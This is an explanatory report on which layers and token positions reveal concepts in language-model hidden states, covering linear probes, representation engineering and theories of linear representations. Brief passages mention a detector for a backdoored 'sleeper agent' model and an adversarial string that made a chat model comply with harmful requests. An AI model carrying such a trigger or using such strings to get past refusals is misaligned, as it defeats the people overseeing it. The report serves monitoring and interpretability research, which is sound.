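# Which layers and token positions best reveal a concept in a language model, and why the last prompt token is informative

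## Hidden states, layers, token positions and probes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which compute a vector of several thousand numbers for every piece of the text at every stage of processing. These vectors are called hidden states, and they hold much more information than the model's visible output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts that researchers have recovered from them the grammatical structure of sentences, whether a statement is true, and the right answer to a question that the model got wrong.

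Researchers who want to read a concept such as happiness, harm or truth from hidden states have to choose a layer (a stage of the computation) and a token position (a place in the text). Many choose the last token of the prompt. Whether that is a good choice depends on how the model computes the hidden states.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units a language model works with. It might split the sentence "She was thrilled by the news." into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Rare words often break into several tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector learned in training that is the same wherever the token occurs. At this point, the vector for "news" contains no information about anyone being thrilled.

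The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For position t, an attention head computes a weight for every position up to t, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. Several heads work in parallel, and the layer adds all their outputs to the vector at t. The second step is a feedforward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to the original size and adds it to the vector at that position.

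Write h(l, t) for the hidden state at position t after layer l, with h(0, t) for the embedding. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer l computes

h′(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attention( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) )

h(l, t) = h′(l, t) + Feedforward( h′(l, t) )

Both steps add to what is already there, so h(l, t) equals the embedding plus everything that the first l layers have added at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Understanding AI from the Inside* by writing the recursion out as a sum. This running total is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. The hidden state at a position is therefore all that the next layer receives from that position.

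In the example, attention can update the vector at "news" to include the fact that this news thrilled someone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. The vector at "the" is used to predict the word after "the". When the model is writing, only the prediction at the last position matters, because the new token goes right after it. The model appends the token and repeats the process.

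### The grid of hidden states

The hidden states form a grid, with a row for every layer and a column for every token position. For a 20-token prompt, which is a sentence or two, a model with 32 layers produces 32 × 20 = 640 hidden states, or 660 with the embeddings. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a 32-layer model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so the 660 vectors would contain about 2.7 million numbers.

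Papers number the rows differently. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, number the embeddings 0, as this report does. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, number the layers from 0, so their "block 24" is the 25th layer. The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in models with different numbers of layers. The 25th layer is 89% of the way through the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, but 78% of the way through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, allows layer positions to be compared across models.

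### Which positions can draw on which words

In the sums above, attention at position t covers only positions 1 to t. This restriction, called the causal mask, matters more than any other for the choice of position. Models that have it, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen, are called decoder models. In the diagram, an x marks each word that can influence the state in that row.

```
              She  was  thrilled  by  the  news  .
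1  She        x    -    -         -   -    -     -
2  was        x    x    -         -   -    -     -
3  thrilled   x    x    x         -   -    -     -
4  by         x    x    x         x   -    -     -
5  the        x    x    x         x   x    -     -
6  news       x    x    x         x   x    x     -
7  .          x    x    x         x   x    x     x
```

The state at "thrilled" would be the same if the sentence went on "by the funeral", because the causal mask stops each position from attending to later tokens. Only the last position can attend to the whole prompt. Luo and Chatziafratis point out that when a question follows a text, the text's own states are the same whatever the question is. The question can only change how later positions use those states.

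An encoder model such as BERT doesn't have this mask. Every token can attend to every other token, so every row of the diagram would be full, and the last position has no special access to the text. BERT also learns differently, filling in blanks from the words on both sides, whereas a decoder model predicts each token from its left context alone (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Engineers can remove the mask from a decoder model. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that Gemma-2 models, which Google had trained with a causal mask, did better on a standard set of language-understanding tasks when fine-tuned without it.

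*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) shows how much the mask can hide. Ok and Lee gave 21 decoder models multiple-choice questions about a passage, which they placed either before or after the question and answer options. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, about the same as with no passage. BERT and two similar encoders showed a gap of only 0.02 percentage points.

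Tests within the decoder models are more informative than comparisons between architectures, because the models compared also differ in size and training. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.46%. When they put the passage last and replaced the options' hidden states with those from the passage-first run, accuracy rose by 6 points. The last token could attend to the whole prompt in either order. But when the passage came last, the options' hidden states could not contain anything from it, and no later token could change them. So being able to attend to the whole prompt at the last position does not guarantee that the model has combined the information in it.

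### What a chat format adds after the user's last word

The last token in the example is a full stop that belongs to the sentence, but in a chat model the last token is usually part of the chat format. A chat is still one long sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*. Fixed marker tokens show where each message begins and ends. Those that come after the user's last word, called turn-boundary tokens, close the user's message and open the reply.

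In the sample conversation in Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the documentation for that model family, the user's question is followed by an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant" and a marker that closes the header. Other formats end differently:

| Model | Tokens after the user's last word | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | end-of-turn marker, then a header containing "assistant" | marker that closes the header |
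| gpt-oss | end-of-message marker, start-of-message marker, "assistant" | the word "assistant" |
| Qwen3, reasoning switched off | end-of-message marker, the opening of an assistant message, an empty reasoning block | a line break |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | marker that closes the instruction | the same marker |

The output of the gpt-oss models begins with the name of a channel, which separates private reasoning from the final answer (OpenAI, 2025). The model therefore uses the state at the last prompt token to predict formatting rather than the first word of the reply.

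Even for one model, the last token of a prompt can depend on a software setting. Hugging Face has an option that adds the opening of the assistant's message to the prompt. With the option off, prompts in many formats end at the marker that closes the user's message. So "the last token" can refer to different positions in two experiments that use the same model and the same texts.

A fixed formatting token has the same embedding in every prompt, so if the hidden state at its position differs between two prompts, the difference must have come from earlier tokens through attention. It is unclear whether the signal there describes the text or the reply that the model is about to write.

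### Linear probes and their scores

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the text from hidden states. The language model itself stays unchanged. For a property with two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the usual linear probe is logistic regression, the form that von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, give:

p = σ( w · h(l, t) + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

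Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in the hidden state, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the text has the property. Training picks the w and b that best fit texts with known labels.

For an amount, such as happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, the probe drops the σ and predicts a number:

ŷ = w · h(l, t) + b

Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖², where y is the true amount for each training text. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of that penalty. Without the second term, a probe with 4,096 weights could match any labels on a few hundred texts, but it would fail on new ones. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses cross-validation within the training data to choose λ from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.

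A simpler way to get a direction is to average the states of texts that have the property, average those of texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is one kind of reading vector. Ribeiro and colleagues score a new input by projecting its state h onto a reading vector v, which gives h · v / ‖v‖. The higher the score, the more of the concept the input should contain.

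Papers on probes commonly report three scores, which should be computed on texts the probe was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe puts in the right class. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Correlation is used when the probe predicts an amount, and measures how closely predicted and true values rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Some papers on amounts instead report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), for instance, computes R² separately for each layer.

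A probe's high score can be misleading. When researchers try hundreds of locations, the best score is partly luck, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the layer on one set of tasks and report the result on another. A probe may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. If the difference is small, the first probe's score is weak evidence that the states encode the property.

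### Decodable and used

If a probe passes these checks, the property is decodable at that layer and position, but this doesn't show whether the language model uses it there. The probe might rely on something that often appears with the concept, such as exclamation marks with happiness. Or, as Barez and colleagues note, the information might be left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

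A model's hidden states can also encode information that its answers fail to express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) finds this for the direction of cause by comparing a linear probe on the hidden state with the model's yes-or-no answer, in the same run, to whether one thing causes another. This mismatch is no objection to using a probe as a monitor, which needs a reliable signal whether or not that signal drives the model's behaviour. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector projects the state at the final token onto a difference of averages, and its AUROC exceeds 0.99.

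To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. One way is steering, which adds a concept's direction to the states during a run. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the probes that detected a concept best were not always the best at steering the model. A probe's weights are not enough to show what the model uses either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split a truth probe into smaller features and showed that those most aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that cause the model's behaviour.

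Another test is to remove a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Behaviour may stay the same because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and a change in behaviour doesn't show that the information is gone. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting a probe's direction hurt accuracy more than deleting any of 200 comparable random directions, but it did not erase the property from the states.

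## The 2023 experiment that asked a model for the amount of a concept

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to measure how much of a concept a text contains from a model's hidden states. They showed the network a series of stimuli, recorded its activity, and fitted a linear model to the recordings. They call this method linear artificial tomography and compare it to brain imaging. For concepts, they recorded at the last prompt token by default, as many later researchers have done.

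### A prompt that stops before the answer

The model receives each text inside a fixed template. For the concept of happiness and the example sentence used earlier, the prompt would be:

```
Consider the amount of happiness in the following:
She was thrilled by the news.
The amount of happiness is
```

The prompt breaks off where an answer would begin, and the method never uses the answer. The researchers run the model once per text and keep only the hidden state at the last position, which gives one vector per layer. The paper writes this as

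A = { Rep(M, T(s))[−1] : s ∈ S }

where S is the set of texts, T(s) is the text s inside the template, Rep returns the model M's hidden states at all positions, and [−1] picks out the last one.

Zou and colleagues default to the last prompt token only for concepts. For behaviours such as lying, they record activations at every token of the model's reply, because the behaviour can affect each new token.

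### From pairs of texts to a reading vector

Zou and colleagues next look for a direction that tracks happiness. They mostly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Unlike taking the difference between two averages, PCA doesn't need labelled texts.

They first sort the texts into pairs, usually at random, and subtract one state in each pair from the other. This cancels whatever the two states have in common, including much of what the template contributes. They then normalise each difference d, and PCA finds the unit vector v that maximises

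Σ ( (d − d̄) · v )²

where d̄ is the average difference. This v, the first principal component, is their reading vector. The score of a new text is the dot product h · v, where h is the text's hidden state at the same layer and position. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

A toy example with two-dimensional states shows the arithmetic:

| Text | State at the last token | Score |
|---|---|---|
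| She was thrilled by the news. | (4, 6) | 7.1 |
| He missed the last bus. | (1, 2) | 2.1 |
| The milk had gone sour. | (1, 3) | 2.8 |
| They won the match. | (5, 6) | 7.8 |

Pair the first text with the second and the third with the fourth. The differences are (3, 4) and (−4, −3). Both have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). PCA subtracts their average, (−0.1, 0.1), which leaves (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7). These lie on a single line, so the reading vector is the unit vector along it, v = (0.71, 0.71). The first text scores 4 × 0.71 + 6 × 0.71 = 7.1. A new text with the state (4, 3) would score about 5, between the happy pair and the unhappy pair. (The real procedure also normalises the states of new texts before scoring them.)

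This calculation uses no labels, but we need at least one to interpret the scores. PCA could just as well return (−0.71, −0.71), which would rank the sour milk above the victory, so Zou and colleagues use labels to choose the sign.

The random order within pairs matters too. Suppose both pairs had put the happier text first. The normalised differences would be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and subtracting their average would remove nearly all the happiness they share. PCA would then return (0.71, −0.71), at right angles to the direction it should find. When Zou and colleagues study behaviours, they use pairs with a fixed order but flip the sign of every second difference.

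PCA finds the largest variation, whatever its cause. If the texts differed more in length than in happiness, the reading vector could track length. Zou and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their question-answering experiments, where a small fraction of runs scored well below the average when a small random sample happened to vary in some superficial feature.

### Why only the second mention can carry the amount

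Zou and colleagues reasoned that because encoders and decoders both learn by predicting tokens, the tokens that name the concept are a natural place to look for information about it. If the name splits into several tokens, such as "truth", "ful" and "ness", a researcher can use the most representative one or average them. In a decoder, the token just before the model's answer is a second candidate.

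The template names the concept twice, but in a decoder only the second mention, which comes after the text, can reflect the amount. The first "happiness" comes before the text, so the causal mask makes its hidden state depend only on the words "Consider the amount of happiness", which are the same in every prompt. For any two texts, the difference between the states at that token is exactly zero at every layer. PCA would find no variation there, and a trained probe could only learn to give every text the same score.

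Naming happiness before the text may still help, because tokens in the text can attend to that first mention. Zou and colleagues removed the whole template rather than one line at a time, so their results don't separate the effect of the first mention from the effect of the closing line.

In an encoder, the concept name in the opening line can attend to the text that follows, so the prompt needs to name the concept only once. An encoder's last token also has no next word to predict, so Zou and colleagues leave out the closing line and read at the concept name. In one test, they prompted DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, to consider the plausibility of a scenario, followed by a story with a possible ending. Reading at "plausibility" picked the right ending 97% of the time. Over six datasets, the method averaged 82%, compared with 69% for contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that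 also works without labels.

### Happiness read at two positions

Zou and colleagues compared token positions in a decoder using a task they call utility estimation, in which the method must give the more pleasant of two short scenarios the higher score. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a forum post from a 2023 research programme mentored by one of the paper's authors, includes some of the pairs. In one pair, the narrator forgets to wear a mask to a nursing home in the worse scenario and to a pet store in the better one. The scenarios often differ in what the events imply rather than in any emotional word.

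Accuracy was high at the concept name "happiness" in middle layers and at the last token, "is", in middle and later layers. The paper shows this in a figure, and its text gives no accuracies for individual layers. These ranges make sense because the word after "happiness" is the same for every scenario, while the word after "is" should depend on the scenario.

An appendix gives accuracies for the two positions from an experiment on misleading prompts, in which the user offers a random guess that the happiness is low or high. It also gives results for asking the model directly. The researchers had the model choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and averaged the phrases' values, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

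| Llama-2 chat model | Source of the score | Plain prompts | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | last token | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| 7B | "happiness" | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| 7B | the model's answer | 80.3% | 57.7% |
| 13B | last token | 80.4% | 71.7% |
| 13B | "happiness" | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| 13B | the model's answer | 78.7% | 66.6% |
| 70B | last token | 79.4% | 73.5% |
| 70B | "happiness" | 79.6% | 79.1% |
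| 70B | the model's answer | 83.9% | 73.3% |

On plain prompts, the two positions scored similarly. The last token was ahead by 2.7 and 1.8 points in the two smaller models and behind by 0.2 in the largest. Reading hidden states also had no clear advantage over asking the model on these prompts, since asking did better at two of the three sizes.

The positions differ much more on the misleading prompts. The user's guess lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points at the last token but by only 0.5 to 2 points at "happiness", and it lowered the accuracy of the model's answers the most. This pattern is consistent with the last-token state containing some of the coming answer as well as the content of the scenario, though an accuracy score can't establish that.

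The appendix leaves it unclear which token was last. Zou and colleagues count "happiness" as the sixth token from the end, and the three tokens of "truthfulness" as the eighth to the sixth. But in the published templates, only four short words follow the concept's name. The prompts therefore seem to have ended with one more token after "is", possibly a space, since the prompt in the forum post ends with one.

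Guessing would give 50% on this task, but the forum post's results suggest a stricter baseline of around 60%. Even random directions reached that accuracy in later layers once the researchers had pointed them towards higher utility, evidently because the states of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios differ along many directions at once. These experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, with about 4,800 test pairs and nearly the same prompt. A direction made by putting the single words "Love" and "Hate" through the template and subtracting the results reached about 78%, and logistic regression trained on thousands of labelled pairs reached about 83%. Zou and colleagues report roughly 80%, which is close to what a linear method with many labels achieves on these data.

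### Emotions across the layers

Zou and colleagues also looked at how emotions separate as a text passes through the layers. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without using words that reveal the emotion. For disgust, one scenario was "Finding a worm in your apple." They ran the scenarios through the 13B Llama-2 chat model and plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method designed to draw high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together.

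Clusters formed gradually from layer to layer, which agrees with the poor results from early layers on the happiness task. In later layers, each of the six emotions had its own cluster. Scenarios that mix two emotions, such as clearing out a workspace for retirement, also formed clusters. A t-SNE plot can show that emotions have become separable, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and the distances between its clusters are hard to interpret. It therefore can't show how well a linear probe would measure the amount of an emotion. Zou and colleagues call their reading vectors for emotions highly effective at classification but give no figure for language models.

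The other results vary more with depth. Accuracy on truthfulness stayed high through nearly all middle and late layers of the 7B chat model, but often fell again in later layers of the base model (the same network before chat training). Another experiment compared a direct reading of an action's risk with the risk calculated from separate readings of probability and utility. The two agreed most clearly in earlier layers.

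### How far the result reaches

The figure that supports the choice of position covers one concept, and the appendix results show that the best position varies by dataset and model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the last token beat every token of the word "truthfulness" in all three models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the token "truth" beat the last token in the 13B model (56.8% to 49.7%) and the 70B model (69.5% to 64.3%).

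The prompt template also includes a direct question about the concept. Without the template, accuracy on the happiness task fell sharply, and the forum post calls the template crucial for separating the scenarios. The experiment therefore supports reading at the last token after a question about the concept, which a monitor reading ordinary conversations would not have.

It is less clear how much of the question the method needs. The templates for morality and power name the concept only before the text, and they end at the marker that opens the model's reply. Accuracy was still 85.0% for morality and 72.5% for power, compared with 81.0% for utility. The datasets differ, so these gaps don't measure how much repeating the concept after the text helps, but the morality result shows that accuracy can be high without it.

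For harmfulness, Zou and colleagues left out the question and gave Vicuna-13B, another chat model, ordinary instructions in its usual chat format. Their reading vector separated harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a string of characters that got the model to comply with most harmful requests, so the score did not depend only on whether the model refused. However, the harmful instructions came from a purpose-built collection and the harmless ones from users' real conversations, so the two sets probably differ in style, and the vector could have partly detected that difference.

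Although Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised, they use labels both to fix the sign and to choose the layer. For probability and risk, they used 25 labelled pairs to select the best layer. On TruthfulQA, they compared the layer chosen on a few labelled examples with the layer that did best on the test itself. For the 13B model, they used the same six questions to find the direction and to choose the layer, and accuracy was 54.2% at the chosen layer and 64.2% at the best one. Someone with no labelled examples could lose a good deal of accuracy by picking the wrong layer within the wide range of "middle and later layers".

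Zou and colleagues say that reading a concept this way is evidence only of correlation. They also tested directions for utility by adding them to the model's hidden states and by removing them. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but adding it barely changed what the model wrote. These tests compared ways of computing a direction and kept the reading position fixed, so they don't show whether the model uses the state at the last token more than the state at "happiness".

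### From one experiment to a default

The recipe spread widely. A 2025 survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, presents linear artificial tomography as a foundational technique and reproduces the template and the formula with its [−1].

Other work also reads the last token, but without asking the model for the amount of a concept. Vogel's *Representation Engineering*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, introduces the software library repeng. The library collects last-token states, subtracts them in pairs and runs PCA at each layer, much as Zou and colleagues do. But its prompts give the model a persona, such as an honest or a dishonest one, and then the beginning of a sentence to continue. At the last token, the model is about to continue that sentence rather than say how much honesty is present, so the original argument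 for reading at that position doesn't directly apply.

By 2026, picking a token by hand, typically the last, had become routine enough for researchers to treat it as a problem. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, cite more than a dozen papers for the practice. In their tests, the average share of concepts they could steer ranged from 26.6% to 61.3%, depending on which of the last four prompt tokens they used. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which tracks how concepts form across layers, also reads at the final token by default and lists the lack of tests at other positions as a known gap.

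## Why next-word prediction should load the last token

The model predicts the next word at the last prompt token, so its hidden state there should contain whatever that prediction requires. This makes the last token a natural place to read a concept. The argument gives an exact result for the final layer, but only an expectation for the layers below.

### From the prompt to the next word

The happiness prompt ends with "The amount of happiness is". The argument for reading at "is" has three premises.

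Because of the causal mask, only the last position can attend to the whole prompt. This means the model could form the answer there, but not that it does, since Ok and Lee showed that a model can attend to a passage without combining it properly with the rest of the prompt. Access to the whole prompt also does little to distinguish "is" from nearby tokens. The word "happiness", just before it, can attend to everything except "is", including the whole scenario.

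The output layer computes the next token's probabilities from the final-layer state at the last position and nothing else. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) therefore study this vector in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* to find out what information a model can lose. If two texts ending in "is" have the same final state at that word, the model must give both the same next-token probabilities.

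The question makes the right next word depend on the amount of happiness. "High" should be more probable after the sentence about thrilling news than after the one about sour milk. This expectation holds only as far as the model can answer the question. Llama-2 chat models ranked about 80% of Zou and colleagues' pairs correctly when asked directly. The expectation fails if the next token is formatting, as in the gpt-oss chat format, where the reply begins with a channel name.

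Together, the premises imply that if the model's answer tracks happiness, the final state at the last token must contain information about happiness. They don't imply that a linear probe could find it.

### The output layer as a ready-made probe

The linear part comes from the softmax function. Let h be the final-layer state at the last position, after the model's last normalisation step, and let u_y be the output vector for token y, which is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, write the probability of the next token as

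p(y) = exp( u_y · h ) / Σ_j exp( u_j · h )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "high" by the probability of "low" cancels that sum, because it is the same for both:

p(high) / p(low) = exp( u_high · h ) / exp( u_low · h ) = exp( (u_high − u_low) · h )

Taking logarithms gives

log [ p(high) / p(low) ] = (u_high − u_low) · h

The right-hand side multiplies a fixed vector by a hidden state, so it is a linear probe with w = u_high − u_low and b = 0. The model learned this probe when it learned to predict words, so it needs no separate training.

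Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (1, 0.5) for "high", (−0.5, 1) for "low" and (0, 1) for "not". Then w = (1.5, −0.5).

| Text | h | p(high) | p(low) | p(not) | w · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was thrilled by the news. | (2, 1) | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| The milk had gone sour. | (−1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 | −2.0 |

For the first text, w · h = 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12, "high" is about 12 times as probable as "low". For the second text, the score is −2, so "low" is about 7 times as probable as "high". The word "not" is more probable after the second text, but this doesn't change the ratio between "high" and "low". Applying the logistic function σ to the scores gives 0.92 and 0.12, the probabilities of "high" if the next word is either "high" or "low".

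Researchers often record the state before the last normalisation step. In Llama models, that step divides the state by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a score, and the learned weights can be folded into w. A linear probe on the raw state can therefore still separate texts where "high" is more probable than "low" from texts where it is less probable, although the exact log-odds also depend on the size of the state.

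### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation covers only one token of the answer. Zou and colleagues offered the model seven answers, ranging from "very low" to "very high". Both of these begin with "very", so the model can predict that word after "is" without determining which of the two answers it will give. The final state could therefore be least informative for the most extreme texts.

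It also covers only the last layer, whereas Zou and colleagues could read happiness at "is" from the middle layers onwards. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the score of the raw final state s splits into a sum:

(u_high − u_low) · s = (u_high − u_low) · ( e + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_L )

Here e is the embedding at the last position and a_l is everything that layer l adds there. This leaves out the learned normalisation weights. If a middle layer has already added a large amount along this direction, a probe at that layer can detect it. But the derivation is also compatible with a middle layer storing happiness along some other direction, which later layers then convert into a preference for "high" or "low".

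Many texts aren't followed by a question. The word after "She was thrilled by the news." might be "She", "It" or "Her", and happiness has little influence on the choice. The log-odds formula still holds for every pair of tokens, but no pair now represents high and low happiness.

The formula also doesn't directly explain how a probe could be more accurate than the model's own answer, as Zou and colleagues' last-token reading was on misleading prompts. A probe along u_high − u_low can't do better than comparing the probabilities of "high" and "low", because it computes the same thing.

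Other directions in the final state can do better, and they too have a meaning in terms of next words. Liu and colleagues assume that the vocabulary contains enough tokens whose output vectors, after subtracting the vector of some reference token 0, point in independent directions and span the whole space. They consider this a mild assumption, since random starting weights almost never violate it. Any probe direction w is then a weighted sum of these differences, w = Σ_j a_j (u_j − u_0), which means that

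w · h = Σ_j a_j log [ p(j) / p(0) ]

Every linear probe on the normalised final state computes a weighted sum of log-odds between possible next tokens. If a misleading hint makes "low" more likely than "high", the probabilities of less likely words might still reflect the scenario, and a probe can use them. This equivalence doesn't hold at a middle layer, where a probe could find information that never affects the next word.

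### Theories of why concepts become linear

Two theories cover more than answer words and try to explain why next-word prediction should give concepts a linear form. Both assume that hidden variables, the concepts, generate the text.

In the theory of Liu and colleagues, a context x is evidence about a set of concepts c, and the concepts determine the next token y:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

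A model that has learned to predict perfectly must give the same probabilities through its softmax. Liu and colleagues set the two expressions equal, take logarithms and compare several next tokens with a reference token. Under their assumptions, this leads to

h(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for every possible combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The final state is then a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts. If two contexts differ in only one concept, their states differ along directions that belong to that concept, and a linear classifier can tell them apart.

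The theory predicts that when no question follows a text, the final state encodes happiness to the extent that happiness would influence how the text continues. This is because the entries of A come from the differences p(c | y_j) − p(c | y_0), which measure how much more strongly the next token y_j suggests the concepts c than y_0 does. If none of the possible next tokens were evidence about happiness, A would contain no differences related to happiness.

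The approximation relies on strong assumptions. The model must have learned the true probabilities, and the context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts. The tokens being compared must also provide nearly the same evidence about the concepts, even though A is built from the differences between them. These two requirements are in tension, so the theorem gives a reason to expect linearity in a real model but doesn't guarantee it.

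Liu and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory on Llama-2 and Pythia models. For each of 27 two-valued concepts, they took pairs that differ only in that concept, computed the difference between their states, and trained a linear classifier. As predicted, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for the others. The test is easy to pass, though, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the differences, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

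Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, focus on the output vectors. Their example is the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". If the odds of male versus female don't depend on the other concepts, then the vector from "queen" to "king" must be parallel to the vector from "woman" to "man", at least within the part of the space that such contexts occupy.

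Real concepts are rarely so independent. Jiang and colleagues therefore also analyse gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. Learning to predict words includes many small classification problems, such as preferring "king" to "queen" after contexts that establish a man. Many directions would separate the contexts perfectly, but gradient descent gradually approaches the one with the widest margin. When word pairs have the same contexts, they share this direction, so their difference vectors become parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem in which the context vectors stay fixed, and find similar patterns in simulations and in Llama-2.

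If "high" and "low" differ in the same concept as "great" and "little", and the differences between their vectors are parallel, one reading vector would work for several wordings of the answer. But in both theories, the context vector is the one the model multiplies by its output vectors, so neither theory covers the middle layers.

### A hidden state also serves later positions

A different pressure in training does act on the middle layers. A language model learns from whole texts, and the loss that training reduces is a sum over positions:

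loss = − Σ_t log p( x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t )

The states at position t directly affect the prediction of the next token. They also affect every later prediction, because later positions attend to them. Training therefore shapes these states both to predict the next token and to carry information that helps predict later tokens.

The two rewards don't apply equally to every layer. Layer l attends to the states that layer l − 1 produced, so no layer attends to the final layer's states, and only the output layer uses them. Later positions can therefore take information from the last prompt token only through its states below the final layer. If the architecture shapes what a model learns, information for the rest of the reply should be in the lower and middle layers, and the final layer should specialise in predicting the next token.

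Early evidence for this specialisation came from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained models with the same six-layer architecture, text and starting weights on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words and translating. They collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and measured how much a state's cluster revealed about the token at its position.

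In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer, while information about the token to be predicted rose. The masked-word model first lost information about the input token, then recovered it in the top two layers, where it had to reconstruct that token. The translation model's encoder, which doesn't predict a word directly, lost much less of this information. Since only the task differed, the task must have caused the different patterns.

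Voita and colleagues saw the same change in grammatical information, using tags that describe how a word combines with the words before and after it. The next-word model first accumulated information about the part of the tag that concerns the preceding words, then lost it while gaining information about the part that concerns the following words. Information is difficult to measure from samples in high dimensions, but a separate method that checked whether the nearest states shared a property gave matching results.

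These models were tiny by today's standards, and none of the texts ended in a question about a concept. The pattern nevertheless suggests that the final layers should keep information about happiness when it helps predict the next word. After "The amount of happiness is", the model has to predict the amount, so describing the text and predicting the next word require the same information. After an ordinary full stop, the two tasks require different information, and a model could discard much of its information about happiness by the final layers.

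### Later tokens in the middle layers

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much one hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. For example, given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", they asked whether the state at "in" contains "York" as well as "New".

They trained linear models to predict later tokens from the state. They also transplanted the state into the same layer of a run on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. The best version used a prompt of ten learned vectors, which they optimised to bring out what the transplanted state contained.

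The next token was easiest to decode at the last layer. For the token after it, the learned prompt did best at layer 14, halfway through the model, where it matched GPT-J's prediction more than 48% of the time. A baseline using only word-pair frequencies reached 20.1%. When GPT-J's confidence in its next token was above 90%, the learned prompt was right about the token after it 95% of the time.

For ordinary lowercase words at layer 14, linear methods were right 21% to 26% of the time, compared with 52% for the learned prompt. A linear probe can therefore miss a good deal of what a state contains about later tokens.

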